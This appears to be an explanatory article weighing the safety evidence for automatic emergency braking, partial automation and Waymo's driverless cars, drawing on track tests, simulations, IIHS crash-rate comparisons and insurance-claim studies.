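Suppose a car has to slow down for traffic ahead 20 times a day, or 7,300 times a year. In Cicchino's General Motors study, drivers without front crash prevention ran into the vehicle ahead about once in 169 insured vehicle years. That would be one failure in 1.2 million slowdowns, and a driverless car would have to be that reliable to match them.

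If AEB fails, the driver can still press the brake pedal. A driverless car has no one to take over, so it also needs a second way to brake and steer in case the first fails.

The third difference is that AEB has to work with whatever speed and distance the driver has chosen before the emergency. In the earlier example of a pedestrian who steps out from behind a parked car 10 metres ahead, a car travelling at 50 km/h was still doing 39 km/h when it reached the person. If it had slowed to 30 km/h before passing the parked car, the same sensors and brakes would have stopped it in about 7 metres.

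Waymo's engineers found that their car slows down early for possible hazards when they tried to put it through European and American track tests for driver assistance, including AEB. Schnelle, Kusano and colleagues report in *Challenges for the Evaluation of Automated Driving Systems* that most of the tests could not run as designed. In one, a child dummy comes out from behind two parked cars. The Waymo car detected the dummy before it disappeared behind them, and slowed down. It also slowed for the parked cars and for a junction further on. To create an emergency, the testers parked two more vehicles beside the first two, blocked the view underneath them and deleted the junction from the car's map.

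The car avoided contact in every run, including those the testers had made harder. Schnelle and colleagues, all Waymo employees, question whether such tests are useful for driverless cars. Passing them proves little about the rest of driving. But a driverless car that hit the dummy would have a serious fault, and buyers and regulators would want to know.

### Waymo's test against an attentive driver

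*Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) describes Waymo's own test for emergencies that other road users cause. The test compares the car with a computer model of a driver who is sober and looking straight at the danger. The model's response times come from recordings of real drivers, and it reacts faster when the danger develops more suddenly. In each scenario the model tries braking, swerving left and swerving right, and Waymo counts the best of the three outcomes, although a real driver would have to pick one.

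Before starting driverless service in San Francisco and central Phoenix, Waymo simulated more than 13,000 scenarios. Many used sensor recordings from a test track, where staff acted out conflicts such as a pedestrian jumping from the back of a double-parked lorry. Waymo sorted the scenarios into 35 groups by the type of conflict. To pass, the car had to have no more collisions than the model in each group, and no more that were likely to cause a serious injury. Waymo reports that it passed, but doesn't give the number of collisions for the car or the model.

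The test depends on having scenarios that represent what the car will meet. To check this, Waymo reviewed 419 simulated collisions based on moments in road testing when a safety driver had taken over. The existing scenarios did not cover 106 of them, a large gap of about one in four, so Waymo added more. The test also leaves out hardware failures, which Waymo assesses separately, and crashes in which the car brakes and another vehicle hits it from behind.

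Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, in *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, do give a share of crashes avoided. They reconstructed fatal crashes from Waymo's service area around Chandler, Arizona, and simulated 16 conflicts in which the Waymo car had to respond to someone else's mistake:

| | Waymo's car | Attentive-driver model |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions avoided | 12 of 16 (75%) | 10 of 16 (62.5%) |
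| Reduction in serious injury risk | 93% | 84% |

A difference of two collisions could easily be due to chance. The comparison also covers only the last moments, because the model takes over at the speed and position that Waymo's software had chosen. A driver who had approached faster would have had less room.

An earlier simulation by the same team suggests a larger benefit from routine driving, because a car that obeys the signals and stays in its lane prevents many crashes without any emergency manoeuvre. Waymo's car avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, for example by running a red light, and 82 percent of crashes when it replaced the other driver.

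### Crash rates on public roads

In July 2026, IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) announced the results of an independent comparison. The full study, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), compares 50 million driverless miles in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin from 2021 to 2024 with 222 billion miles driven by people in the same urban areas and years. The human mileage excludes motorways, which Waymo did not yet use without a driver.

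The hard part was deciding what counts as a crash. NHTSA required driverless-car companies to report even a scraped bumper, while people don't report about half of their crashes to the police. The three researchers therefore read the companies' descriptions of 736 crashes and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported each one. They answered yes or maybe for 22 percent, including 64 crashes of Waymo cars with no human driver:

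| Crash type | Waymo crashes | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% fewer (60 to 75) |
| Striking the vehicle ahead | 2 | 0.04 | 0.43 | 91% fewer (63 to 98) |
| Struck from behind | 13 | 0.26 | 0.43 | 40% fewer (65% fewer to 3% more) |
| Side or angled impact | 23 | 0.46 | 1.18 | 61% fewer (41 to 74) |
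| Single vehicle | 4 | 0.08 | 0.54 | 85% fewer (60 to 94) |
| Non-fatal injury | 14 | 0.28 | 1.49 | 81% fewer (68 to 89) |

(The two rear-end rows cover only crashes between two vehicles.)

The reduction was 76 percent in Phoenix, 71 percent in Los Angeles and 35 percent in San Francisco. In Austin the rate was slightly higher than for humans, but Waymo had only two crashes there. The figure for being struck from behind does not suggest that the cars often brake hard unnecessarily.

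The result depends on the researchers' judgement, but only large errors would overturn it. They judged another 308 driverless Waymo crashes too minor to count, and 139 of those would have to be reportable for Waymo's rate to equal the human rate. Across all the companies, police were involved in 16 percent of the crashes excluded as too minor. Counting 16 percent of Waymo's 308 would still leave its rate 44 percent below the human rate.

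Differences in where the cars drove are harder to rule out. Waymo's cars drove mostly within San Francisco, while the human figures include Oakland and other surrounding areas. Almost half of Waymo's crashes were on roads with speed limits of 25 mph (40 km/h) or less, compared with 8 percent of the human drivers' crashes. Waymo's injury figure also looks better because 31 of the 64 Waymo cars were empty.

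The study can't show whether driverless cars prevent deaths. At the human rate, Waymo's cars would have been in about 1.1 fatal crashes over 50 million miles. They were in none, but even at the human rate that would happen by chance about one time in three.

Waymo's own figures are more favourable. Its latest peer-reviewed comparison covers 56.7 million miles. According to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*, the comparison found 85 percent fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries than for human drivers, 96 percent fewer at intersections and 92 percent fewer with pedestrians. Waymo has since extended the count on its website to 271.3 million miles, up to June 2026. Its cars had three crashes with serious or fatal injuries over that distance, and Waymo estimates that human drivers would have had about 58.

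Waymo compares its cars only with other passenger vehicles and adjusts for the parts of each city where they drive, which IIHS did not do. Waymo reports an 82 percent reduction in injury crashes, but it also assumes that 32 percent of such crashes by human drivers are not reported to the police. Without that correction, the reduction would be about 74 percent.

None of this automatically applies to other companies, which don't publish enough mileage data to calculate a crash rate. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) instead uses quasi-induced exposure, as studies of AEB do, to compare the mix of crash types across all the companies that report to NHTSA. Its results are consistent with Waymo's large reductions at intersections and in single-vehicle crashes, but they can't show whether the other companies' cars crash less often overall. Two companies gave up their driverless programmes after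 crashes involving pedestrians. An Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, and in 2023 a car operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, dragged one who had been thrown into its path.

### Would the result hold if the human drivers had AEB?

The IIHS comparison includes every kind of vehicle, new and old, and does not separate those with AEB. HLDI estimated that 28 percent of registered passenger vehicles had front crash prevention in 2022, so most of the human drivers probably drove vehicles without it.

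If AEB prevents 49 percent of rear-end crashes, fitting it to every car instead of 28 percent of cars would reduce them by a further 41 percent. Human drivers had 1.27 rear-end crashes per million miles, including those with three or more vehicles. As a rough estimate, removing 41 percent of these would lower the total human crash rate from 4.06 to about 3.54 per million miles and reduce Waymo's advantage from 68 to 64 percent. The advantage shrinks so little because AEB mainly addresses one type of crash, while Waymo's cars also have far fewer side impacts and single-vehicle crashes.

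Insurance claims give a similar answer. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study of Waymo's claims over 25.3 million miles, which used two groups of human drivers for comparison:

| Waymo compared with | Property damage claims | Bodily injury claims |
|---|---|---|
| All drivers | 88% fewer | 92% fewer |
| Drivers of recent cars with modern driver assistance | 86% fewer | 90% fewer |

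These figures imply that drivers of the recent cars had 14 percent fewer property damage claims and 20 percent fewer injury claims than drivers in general, though some of that difference may come from the kind of people who own new cars. Waymo's advantage over the drivers of recent cars was still much larger.

### When the car drives and a person supervises

Partial automation, SAE's Level 2, continuously steers and keeps its distance from the car ahead while the driver watches. It is a less natural step from AEB to a driverless car than it might seem, because it relies on the driver to step in when the system fails, which reverses their roles in AEB. People are bad at this because supervising is monotonous and many trust the system too much.

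HLDI first reported "early evidence" in a bulletin that Nissan's version, ProPILOT Assist, was preventing crashes, but its 2021 analysis did not support this. Nissan Rogues with a warning and AEB had 8 percent fewer property damage claims, and neither adaptive cruise control nor ProPILOT Assist reduced them further (IIHS, 2024). Lane centring also added no measurable benefit on BMWs.

Claims data don't show where a crash happened, and drivers use these systems mainly on motorways. Cicchino (2024) therefore used police reports from 17 states in *Convenience or safety system?* to separate crashes on motorways from those on slow roads. Compared with Nissan Rogues that had no crash avoidance features, rear-end crash rates were 49 percent lower with AEB, 54 percent lower with AEB and adaptive cruise control, and 62 percent lower with ProPILOT Assist.

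Cicchino found that headlights were a likelier explanation for that than partial automation. Rogues with ProPILOT Assist were more likely to have good headlights, and the differences in crash rates were greatest in the dark. The apparent benefit was also just as large on roads with speed limits of 35 mph (56 km/h) or less, where drivers would rarely use the system because its lane centring works below 37 mph only behind another vehicle.

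Even a perfect partial automation system would prevent few crashes beyond those AEB can prevent. Interstates carry 26 percent of American traffic but have only 10 percent of the crashes. If half of those were rear-end crashes and AEB prevented half of them, the remaining rear-end crashes on interstates would be about 2.5 percent of all crashes. The cars in these studies are from 2013 to 2019, so newer systems may do better. For now, IIHS president David Harkey compares partial automation to conveniences such as "power windows or heated seats".

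### Better ordinary cars or driverless fleets?

The American road death rate has stayed between about 1.1 and 1.4 per 100 million miles since 2014, although ESC and AEB were spreading. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) argues from this that ordinary cars can get little safer, so further progress would have to come from driverless cars. That does not follow, because most cars still lack AEB and more speeding or distraction could hide a real benefit, as with the national trends cited against ESC.

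Waymo's record is a better argument for driverless fleets. Jonathan Slotkin, a neurosurgeon who spent weeks analysing it, argues for them on public-health grounds in eWeek's *Waymo’s Driverless Cars Cut Serious Crashes by 91%, New Data Shows* (2025). The Governors Highway Safety Association, which represents state safety officials, wants people to judge the cars by "progress, not perfection", as they did with AEB, according to its *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*.

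The case for ordinary cars is that carmakers can fit millions of them a year with features that warn or intervene in an emergency, and HLDI's studies show that each additional feature tends to reduce claims a little more. In Scanlon and colleagues' simulation, the model of an attentive driver removed 84 percent of the serious injury risk, close to Waymo's 93 percent, which suggests that attention alone can prevent many serious injuries. Driver assistance can supply some of that attention, but current AEB does so only for the last second or two before a crash.

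Driverless fleets are still tiny. Waymo drove about 100 million miles in the first half of 2026, or 200 million a year at that pace, while Americans drive about 3.2 trillion miles a year. Even if Waymo's mileage doubled every year, it would need almost 11 years to reach a tenth of that total. Fleets could also add traffic, partly by driving around empty, and Teoh and colleagues warn that the extra traffic could reduce or even reverse the benefit to the population as a whole. Until driverless fleets are much larger, road deaths will depend mostly on cars with human drivers, and on how well those cars brake and steer when the driver makes a mistake.
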